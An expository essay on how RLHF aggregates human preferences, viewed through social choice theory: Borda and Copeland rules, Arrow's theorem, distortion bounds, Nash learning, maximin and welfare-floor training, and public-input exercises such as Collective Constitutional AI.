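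Some developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before they fit the reward, which discards the size of the majority. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. Blue beats two others, red one and green none, so blue now wins.

### Duplicates and reversed unanimity

Under Borda count, the result can depend on which answers annotators see. In the example, red wins only if green makes up more than a fifth of the answers drawn for comparison. Suppose the model that generates the answers gives the red answer in four slightly different wordings, and annotators don't care which one they get. Green is then one answer in six, so blue wins instead of red, even though nobody's preferences among the three colors have changed.

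Language models often produce near-duplicate answers, so this problem matters more in practice for RLHF than for elections. Halpern and colleagues report a remedy by Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang, which gives less weight to answers that have many close neighbours. Adding another paraphrase then barely changes the rewards. Someone still has to decide how to measure closeness, and two answers that differ by one word may have very different meanings.

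Another failure comes from the limits of the reward model. If each answer's reward can be set independently, the rewards always preserve a unanimous preference, because an answer that everybody prefers to another has the higher Borda count. But a real reward model must score answers that nobody has compared, so it computes each reward from the answer's features, using a limited set of parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, fitting it with Bradley–Terry or any similar loss can reverse a unanimous preference.

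A version of their construction shows how a fitted reward can rank one answer below another that everyone likes less. Three answers have the features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A majority of people weight the two features 1 and 1, so they rank the answers in that order. The rest weight them −1 and 0, which gives the reverse order. The best-fitting reward spaces the three answers evenly, which requires giving the second feature no weight. Adding a near-copy of each answer hardly changes the fit if the copies are close enough to the originals. The copy of (0, 0) is at (−0.01, 0.02), which both groups value 0.01 higher than the original. The fitted reward still depends almost entirely on the first feature, which is lower in the copy, so it ranks the copy below the original.

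*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares fitting a reward model to spending a limited budget. Disagreement between people keeps the fitted rewards small, and the comparisons that are most common or involve the largest differences determine how those rewards are distributed, so a slight preference can be overridden even if everyone shares it.

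Hollender and Kraiczy show that a more flexible reward model can still violate unanimity. This holds for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitable limits on their parameters. Their examples need more answers as the model becomes more flexible, with 112 carefully placed answers for a polynomial of degree 10. The theorems therefore show that the failure is possible, but not how common it is in the much larger models that labs use. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that unanimity holds for weighted sums in an idealised case where the comparisons point evenly in all directions and involve differences of equal size, which suggests that choosing the comparisons well could help.

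Switching to majority labels does not help here. Ge and colleagues prove that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, every rule that considers only which option the majority prefers in each comparison can reverse a unanimous preference. But they also construct a rule that respects both unanimity and majorities, by adapting Copeland's rule and forbidding such reversals.

### Does Arrow's theorem make alignment impossible?

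Abhilash Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) argued from impossibility theorems that RLHF cannot align a system with everyone through a democratic process. If the argument rests on Arrow's theorem, it relies on Arrow's four conditions. An unrestricted reward model meets all of them except independence of irrelevant alternatives. For example, blue beats red by 3 votes to 2 when green is not an option, but adding green puts red ahead even though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

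RLHF fails one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem, and whether this matters depends on the use. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) warn against reading the theorem as proof that public input is unworkable, because which conditions are desirable depends on the decision. They also point out that, unlike in an election, the possible answers in RLHF are unlimited, each annotator sees only a few of them, and the goal is to score new answers rather than pick a winner.

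In welfare economics there was a fair case for relaxing independence, since preferences over unavailable options can carry information about fairness. That case is weaker for RLHF. Someone chose the reference point in the bread-and-wine function for a reason, whereas the answers in a training set are there because a language model generated them.

A different argument concerns majority cycles. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with three answers, in which two-thirds of people prefer the first to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. No set of rewards can match these shares, because the first answer's reward would have to be 0.69 higher than the second's, the second's 0.69 higher than the third's, and the third's 0.69 higher than the first's.

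Dong and colleagues also cite a result by Kaizhao Liu and colleagues (2025) that the probability of a majority cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the pool of annotators grows. Adding annotators can't have this effect by itself. If all annotators agree, there is never a cycle, and even if each ranks the answers completely at random, the chance of a cycle among three answers settles at about 9% as the number of annotators grows. The effect also requires many answers. If 150 randomly ranked answers are split into 50 separate groups of three, the chance that at least one group has a cycle is about 99%.

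Real preferences are much less random than this, since most people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one. And a cycle somewhere among 150 answers may involve only poor ones that the chatbot would never give. If there is a cycle among the best answers, a majority would prefer another answer to whichever one a developer picks, even without a reward model. The argument does show that no single score can record all the majority preferences when there is a cycle. The colour example shows that a score can also get them wrong when there isn't one.

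The other way to avoid the impossibility in Arrow's theorem is to compare people's utilities. Rewards are numbers on a common scale, as comparable utilities would be, but they contain no direct information about how much each person cares, because the reward model derives them from how many people prefer one answer to another.

### What the comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government grants for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grants less. The majority gains a little convenience, and some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

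More data might seem enough to show how much the grants matter to the poorer students, because people choose more consistently when they care more. Suppose a person with utilities u(A) and u(B), both between 0 and 1, chooses A with probability σ(η(u(A) − u(B))), where η measures how sharply choices respond to utility. At η = 1, the person picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 only 73% of the time, and at η = 10 almost always.

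Take η = 10 and two populations:

| | 20% of people | 80% of people | Choose A | Average utility of A | Average utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | A worth 1, B worth 0 | A worth 0, B worth 0.051 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Population 2 | A worth 0, B worth 1 | A worth 0.051, B worth 0 | 50% | 0.04 | 0.20 |

If each person makes one comparison, the two populations produce identical data, however many people take part, even though A is almost five times as good as B in one and almost five times as bad in the other. The minority already chooses the same option almost every time, so caring even more would hardly change its choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data.

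*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss of welfare by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a method achieves. A distortion of 1 means no loss. If each person makes one comparison, η is large and there are many answers, every method has a distortion of at least about η/2 on some population. For standard reward learning with no limit on drift, the distortion is at least about η and at most of order η². At η = 10, the lower bound for any method is about 5 and the upper bound for reward learning is about 25.

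The limit on drift can make the distortion much worse. Suppose annotators mostly compare answers with some answer C that the starting model hardly ever gives. The reward model will fit the comparisons with C closely and the rare comparisons between A and B poorly. But the trained model can't move far enough from the starting model to give C often, so the choice that matters is between A and B, and the rewards may rank those two in the wrong order. In such cases the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with η, and under some ways of sampling the pairs it is unbounded.

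Gölz and colleagues' exponential example depends on a mismatch between the answers annotators compare and those the starting model tends to give. They leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match. Worst cases also need not be typical, and Haghtalab has since co-written a follow-up subtitled *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*.

All these bounds use the same η for everyone. That is an interpersonal comparison, because it treats equally consistent choices as a sign of equally strong preferences. If some people are more decisive than others but don't care more, the model will overstate how much the decisive people care.

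### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

The method that achieves the floor of about η/2 doesn't use rewards. It builds on maximal lotteries, a voting rule that assigns a probability to each answer. The rule can be described using a game in which two players each pick an answer, and a player's payoff is the margin by which people prefer that player's answer to the other's. A maximal lottery is a way of picking at random that does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

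If one answer beats every other in a majority vote, the maximal lottery always picks it, so in the colour example it picks blue. If the majorities form a cycle, the lottery chooses at random among the answers in the cycle. Suppose A beats B by 10 percentage points, B beats C by 20, and C beats A by 30. The lottery then picks A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/6. Compared with always picking A, it loses by 10 points half the time, when it picks B, and wins by 30 a sixth of the time, when it picks C, so on average it ties. It also ties on average with always picking B or always picking C.

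Nash learning from human feedback applies this to language models. Developers train a model to give answers that people prefer to those of a rival model, and the rival improves along with it until neither can gain. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that this approximates a maximal lottery. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion stays at about η/2 regardless of the limit on drift or how developers choose the pairs. The method doesn't require summarising a cycle in a single score, and exact duplicates don't affect the result, though Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates still can.

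The best possible worst-case guarantee is η/2, but even that may be poor. Nash learning would not help the students who need Pell Grants, because a majority prefers answers that leave the grants out, and a maximal lottery follows the majority however little it cares. Nash learning uses pairwise data more faithfully than RLHF does, but the data still don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

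### Asking each person twice

Suppose half of all choices favour A over B. Either everyone is indifferent, or the population is split into two firm camps. We can't distinguish these cases from one choice per person, but we can if each person chooses twice, because indifferent people choosing at random will repeat their first choice about half the time, while people in firm camps will nearly always repeat theirs.

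The distinction matters for any welfare function that gives extra weight to the badly off. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare ranks the first answer higher. They cite two research groups who showed that one comparison per person is not enough to determine which answer such a function ranks higher. With two comparisons per person, and under certain structural conditions, developers can work out how common each type of preference is, and could then maximise whatever welfare function they choose. Letting people pick the best of three answers can have a similar effect, and the time someone takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

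This requires developers to record which choices came from the same person and to use a rule that takes those links into account. Gölz and colleagues prove that, even with several comparisons per person, the η/2 floor remains for any rule that gives no more than an equal share of the probability to an answer that loses every majority vote. Borda count and maximal lotteries are both such rules. If the first population above changed slightly, A could receive 49% of the choices and still have more than four times the average utility of B. A developer who wanted to maximise average utility would then have to choose A, even though most choices went against it.

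## How can the aggregation be made explicit, and whose judgments should enter it?

A developer who doesn't want Borda count by default has to choose another rule, and looking harder at people's rankings doesn't settle which. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, illustrate this with 23 voters and three options:

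| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Three voting rules, all with serious defenders, pick different winners here. Borda count puts C first, with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first-place votes, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs breaks a majority cycle at its narrowest majority, so it discards A's one-vote win over B and puts B first.

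Conitzer and colleagues propose two ways of building an openly chosen rule into training, both of which they call reinforcement learning from collective human feedback. In the first, each member of a jury ranks the same answers to a prompt. A voting rule merges their rankings into one, and the reward model learns from that. This changes little else in the usual procedure, but it needs more labels, and rankings still don't record how strongly anyone feels.

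In the second approach, a model learns to predict how a particular person would rate an answer from a description of them. Developers draw up a sample of descriptions that matches the population the system will affect, predict a rating for each, and combine the ratings with a welfare function such as the sum or the product. This could correct for an unrepresentative pool of annotators. However, the correction is meant to include the kinds of people who rarely annotate, and the predictions are likely to be worst for them.

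Evaluators can also gain by exaggerating their ratings. Suppose one evaluator thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. If the developer averages the ratings, the first evaluator can report 0 and pull the average from 5 down to 4, closer to the 3 they wanted. Using the median removes this incentive because the median stays at 6 either way, but it stays there because it ignores how far below 6 the first evaluator's rating is.

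### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, used maximin welfare, with groups of annotators in place of individuals. Their method has three steps:

1. Start with one reward model per group, and assign each annotator to the model that makes their recorded choices most probable.
2. Refit each reward model to the choices of its own annotators, and repeat both steps until the groups settle.
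3. Train the chatbot in rounds. In each round, find the group whose reward model gives the chatbot the lowest average score, and adjust the chatbot to raise that score, with the usual penalty for drift.

The first test of MaxMin-RLHF used GPT-2, a small model even then, trained to write film reviews. In the simulated feedback, 80% of annotators wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive, long-winded reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. The second test used a model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 played the annotators and judged the results. The table shows how often each of two groups preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

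| Training method | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| One reward model, groups of equal size | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, group 1 ten times larger | 55.1% | 45.1% |

The last row shows how much a single reward model can disadvantage a minority. But Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have trained the MaxMin version on groups of equal size, so the middle row is the fairer comparison, and MaxMin's advantage is smaller there.

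Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. They found that MaxMin-RLHF serves small minorities badly, and that a minority needs to be about 20% of the annotators to get close to parity. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's data, so the smallest group gets the least accurate one. They instead learn a set of shared features from everyone's choices, and only the weights on those features from each group's own choices. This raised win rates by up to 20%, and it helps to the extent that the groups have something in common.

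Maximin has a more basic problem that more data won't fix. It requires comparable levels of utility, but pairwise choices don't reveal levels, because the Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences between rewards. Suppose group 1's rewards for answers A and B are 3 and 1, and group 2's are 0 and 2. Maximin picks B, where the lower reward is 1 instead of 0. Adding 3 to both of group 2's rewards fits its choices equally well, but now maximin picks A, where the lower reward is 3. A developer therefore has to choose a zero point for each group, such as its average reward under the starting model. The worst-off group is then the one that has gained least from training, which may not be the one that most needs help. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose favoured answers are most spread out, so a low reward seems to reflect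 how fussy a group is more than how badly off it is.

Developers can also use a welfare function to decide whose feedback to collect. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, start with AI-generated guesses at everyone's preferences and use a limited budget to replace some of them with real answers. They define a person's utility as the accuracy of that person's labels, and add up these utilities with a formula that favours people whose labels are poor. In simulations that also gave extra weight to a chosen group, real answers to 20% of the comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap between training on guesses alone and training on correct labels. Accuracy has the same units for everyone, so this avoids the problem of levels, but it also gives a mistake about someone's favourite joke the same weight as a mistake about their medical advice.

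### Setting a floor under each person's welfare

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) makes it much easier to calculate the effects of a welfare objective. It assumes that each person values an option by weighting its features and adding them up. It summarises a model by its impact, which is how much more of each feature the model delivers than a coin toss between the options would. A person's welfare is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by that person's weight for the feature.

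Suppose a chatbot chooses equally often between a detailed and a brief answer and between a warm and a formal one. Ana gains 3 units of utility from a detailed answer rather than a brief one, and 1 from a warm answer rather than a formal one. Ben loses 2 from detail and gains 1 from warmth. The sum of their utilities is highest if the chatbot is always detailed and warm. Compared with deciding each choice by coin toss, Ana then gains an average of 1 per choice and Ben loses an average of 0.25.

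A developer might add the condition that nobody is worse off than under a coin toss. The best policy is then to stay warm but give the detailed answer only 75% of the time, which leaves Ana with 0.625 and Ben with 0. The total falls from 0.75 to 0.625. Ben now counts one and a half times as much as Ana, because at that weight Ana's gain from detail equals Ben's loss.

The same reasoning works with thousands of people and many features. The achievable impacts form a shape with flat sides and no dents, and both total welfare and each person's welfare are linear functions on it. Maximising welfare subject to floors is therefore a linear programme, which computers solve routinely. The solution always maximises a weighted sum of utilities, with extra weight for anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor. Harsanyi's theorem left the weights open, and here the floors partly determine them.

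Wojtowicz and colleagues applied this to human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, in which a vehicle must hit one of two groups. In the chatbot data, which covered 2,387 people, maximising the sum and RLHF each left some people worse off than a coin toss would. Floors prevented this but reduced average welfare, and a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's accounted for most of the reduction.

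They also tested a random dictatorship, which answers each question as one randomly chosen person would. Nobody can gain by lying, because a person's answer matters only if they are chosen. The sum of utilities fell short of the highest achievable by 15.7% for kidneys, 26.0% for chatbot answers, 31.0% for food donations and 41.8% for trolley problems. The loss was larger where majorities were narrower. In principle it can be almost total, if a few people care enormously about something and most people mildly prefer the opposite.

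RLHF is close to a random dictatorship in one respect. If a pooled reward model picks between pairs of answers with its fitted probabilities, and the questions are the same as in training, its effect on welfare is the same as asking a random annotator each time. So if annotators' choices contain no noise, none of them can gain by lying. This theorem is consistent with the colour example, where lying under Borda count worked by changing which colour came first. The theorem leaves out the last step of RLHF, which pushes the chatbot towards the top-scoring answer and so makes it matter a great deal which answer comes first.

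### Putting respondents on one scale

These calculations assume that Ana's 3 and Ben's 2 are in the same units. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) needs the same assumption to average people's views on allocating donor hearts. Respondents compared outcomes of the whole system instead of individual patients. In one comparison, the second option meant 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list but 95 fewer patients transplanted within a year, including 55 fewer from disadvantaged communities.

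After about 40 such questions per person, an algorithm estimated the weight each respondent put on each of six objectives. On average, years of life gained got a weight of 0.37, survival on the waiting list 0.28, and the distance hearts travel only 0.04. In a simulation of 2019, a policy trained on the averaged weights achieved 95% of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the existing US policy. Always choosing the patient with the most predicted years to gain achieved 92%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on finely balanced weights.

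Doubling all six of a person's weights would not change the answers, so Zilberstein and colleagues write that averaging "requires fixing a common normalization". They use two, one that makes each person's weights add up to 1 and one that makes the squares of those weights add up to 1.

The choice of normalisation can change whether a policy raises or lowers the average, even when respondents' preferences stay the same. Suppose one respondent cares only about years of life and another cares equally about all six objectives. A new policy would raise the score for years of life by 0.2 and lower each of the other five by 0.16. The first respondent gains 0.2 under either normalisation. If the weights add up to 1, the second loses 0.1, so the policy raises the average. If the squares of the weights add up to 1, the second respondent's weights are about 0.41 each and the loss is 0.245, so the policy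 lowers the average.

Normalising is therefore an interpersonal comparison, though it looks like a technical step. Making everyone's weights add up to 1 assumes that everyone would gain equally if all six objectives went from worst to best. That may be a reasonable way to give respondents an equal say, but it is a less plausible description of how much a patient on the waiting list and a healthy academic each have at stake.

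### When parity makes both groups worse off

Researchers on automated decisions, such as loan approvals, have mostly defined fairness as some form of equality between people or groups. Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, argue that this overlooks welfare and risk. A system that gives everyone a benefit of 1 is equal, but one that gives half the people 2 and the other half 3 is better for everybody. They propose judging a system from behind a veil of ignorance, as in Harsanyi's thought experiment. The resulting measures belong to the same family as the sum and the product. Developers can impose a minimum level of welfare while training a system for accuracy, and in the paper's experiments this often limited inequality as well.

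In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2020), Lily Hu and Yiling Chen took the criticism further by proving that tightening a parity constraint, which limits the gap between two groups' results, can leave both groups worse off. Suppose a bank can use one of two scoring rules. The first approves 60% of group 1 and 50% of group 2, and the second approves 45% of each. If the law allows a gap of 10 percentage points, the bank can use the first rule. If the law allows only 5, the bank must use the second, and both groups get fewer loans. Any welfare function that rises with each group's approvals would rank the first rule higher.

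Parity constraints may still be justified. A legislator may want equal approval rates because of past discrimination, or because unequal rates are an insult whatever their effect on the number of loans. But someone who defends parity because it helps the disadvantaged group should check that it does.

### Who gets asked?

The weights in the heart study came from 26 people recruited through academic communities. Much of the feedback behind language models has come from crowdworkers on platforms such as Mechanical Turk. Conitzer and colleagues would start with everyone a system affects. When that is too many people to ask, they suggest asking a representative sample, such as a citizens' assembly, relying on elected representatives, or letting people delegate their say. Small children and animals would need someone to speak for them.

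The best-known attempt at something like this is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023. A constitution here is a list of written principles that a language model, in place of human annotators, uses to judge answers during training. About 1,000 US adults, chosen to be representative by age, gender, income and region, voted on one another's proposed principles and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast over 38,000 votes.

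Software sorted the participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion, and Anthropic selected statements that had support in both. A statement's score is the product of the two groups' rates of agreement, which is a form of Nash welfare with groups in place of people. If 90% of one group and 30% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.27. A statement with 55% support in each scores 0.30 and ranks higher, even though fewer people overall agree with it when the groups are the same size. Multiplying the rates favours common ground, but it also gives a small group as much influence as a large one, and the groups themselves depend on the sorting method.

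Anthropic then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, people found them equally helpful and harmless, and they gave similar results on a test of political opinions. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. The measured effects were modest, perhaps because the two constitutions shared about half their ideas. Anthropic also kept a good deal of control over the public's constitution by writing the opening statements, removing some of the public's, merging similar ones and rewording the rest as training instructions.

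OpenAI took a different approach in 2025, when it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive questions. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they didn't, OpenAI drafted changes, adopted some, and deferred or rejected the others. It treated the rankings as evidence to consider, and no rule required it to act on them.

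Both exercises also came late in development. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, list earlier decisions the public might have views on, including whether to build a system, what data to train it on and what objective to give it. They accept that many people would need time to deliberate, or expert intermediaries such as advocacy groups, to form a view on technical choices. They also think some groups should count for more at some stages than at others, and that a democratic body should set those weights. Someone would still have to decide who sits on that body and how it votes.

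### Moral theories as voters

Conitzer and colleagues describe a system that aggregates over several ethical principles instead of over people. It learns to rate answers separately by each principle and then combines the ratings. In work on moral uncertainty, philosophers have studied the similar problem of what to do when one isn't sure which moral theory is right.

William MacAskill, in *Normative Uncertainty as a Voting Problem* (2016), treats each theory as a voter whose vote is weighted by the probability one gives that theory. For theories that only rank options, he recommends Borda count. If the two camps in the colour example were theories with probabilities of 60% and 40%, red would win again. MacAskill sees this as an advantage, because red is a close second on the likelier theory while blue comes last on the other. He also argues for Borda count over rules that always choose a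 majority winner when there is one, because under those rules, becoming more confident in a theory can lead to an outcome that the theory ranks lower.

Borda count ignores how much is at stake. Among three options, a theory that rates one as catastrophic and the other two as nearly equal gets the same influence as a theory that rates all three as about equally good. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord try to account for stakes in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), which develops Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain before they vote, so those who care intensely about one issue can give way on others in exchange for support.

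Under majority voting, the delegates for a theory with 51% of the seats would never need to bargain. Newberry and Ord therefore propose that each option should win with a probability equal to its share of the votes. This is a random dictatorship among the delegates, and it gives even the largest group a reason to compromise instead of risking a loss in the random draw.

If we multiply each theory's probability by what is at stake on that theory and add up the results, the answer depends on the units used for each theory. Suppose someone gives 90% to a theory on which option A is better than option B by 1 unit, and 10% to a theory on which B is better by 5. The sum favours A, by 0.9 to 0.5. If the second theory's numbers are all doubled, the sum favours B, by 1 to 0.9. Dividing Ana's utilities by ten created the same problem for people, and the proposed solutions are similar. MacAskill and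 others have suggested scaling the theories so that every theory's values vary by the same amount across the options, which is a normalisation like the one in the heart study. Bargaining needs no common unit, but the result depends on what each theory's delegates would get if the talks failed.

The comparison may be even harder for theories than for people. Two patients have similar bodies and can describe their pain, which gives an observer some evidence about who is suffering more. There is no similar basis for comparing a theory that forbids lying with one that counts only happiness, and it is not obvious that there is any fact about whether a particular lie matters more under one theory than the other.
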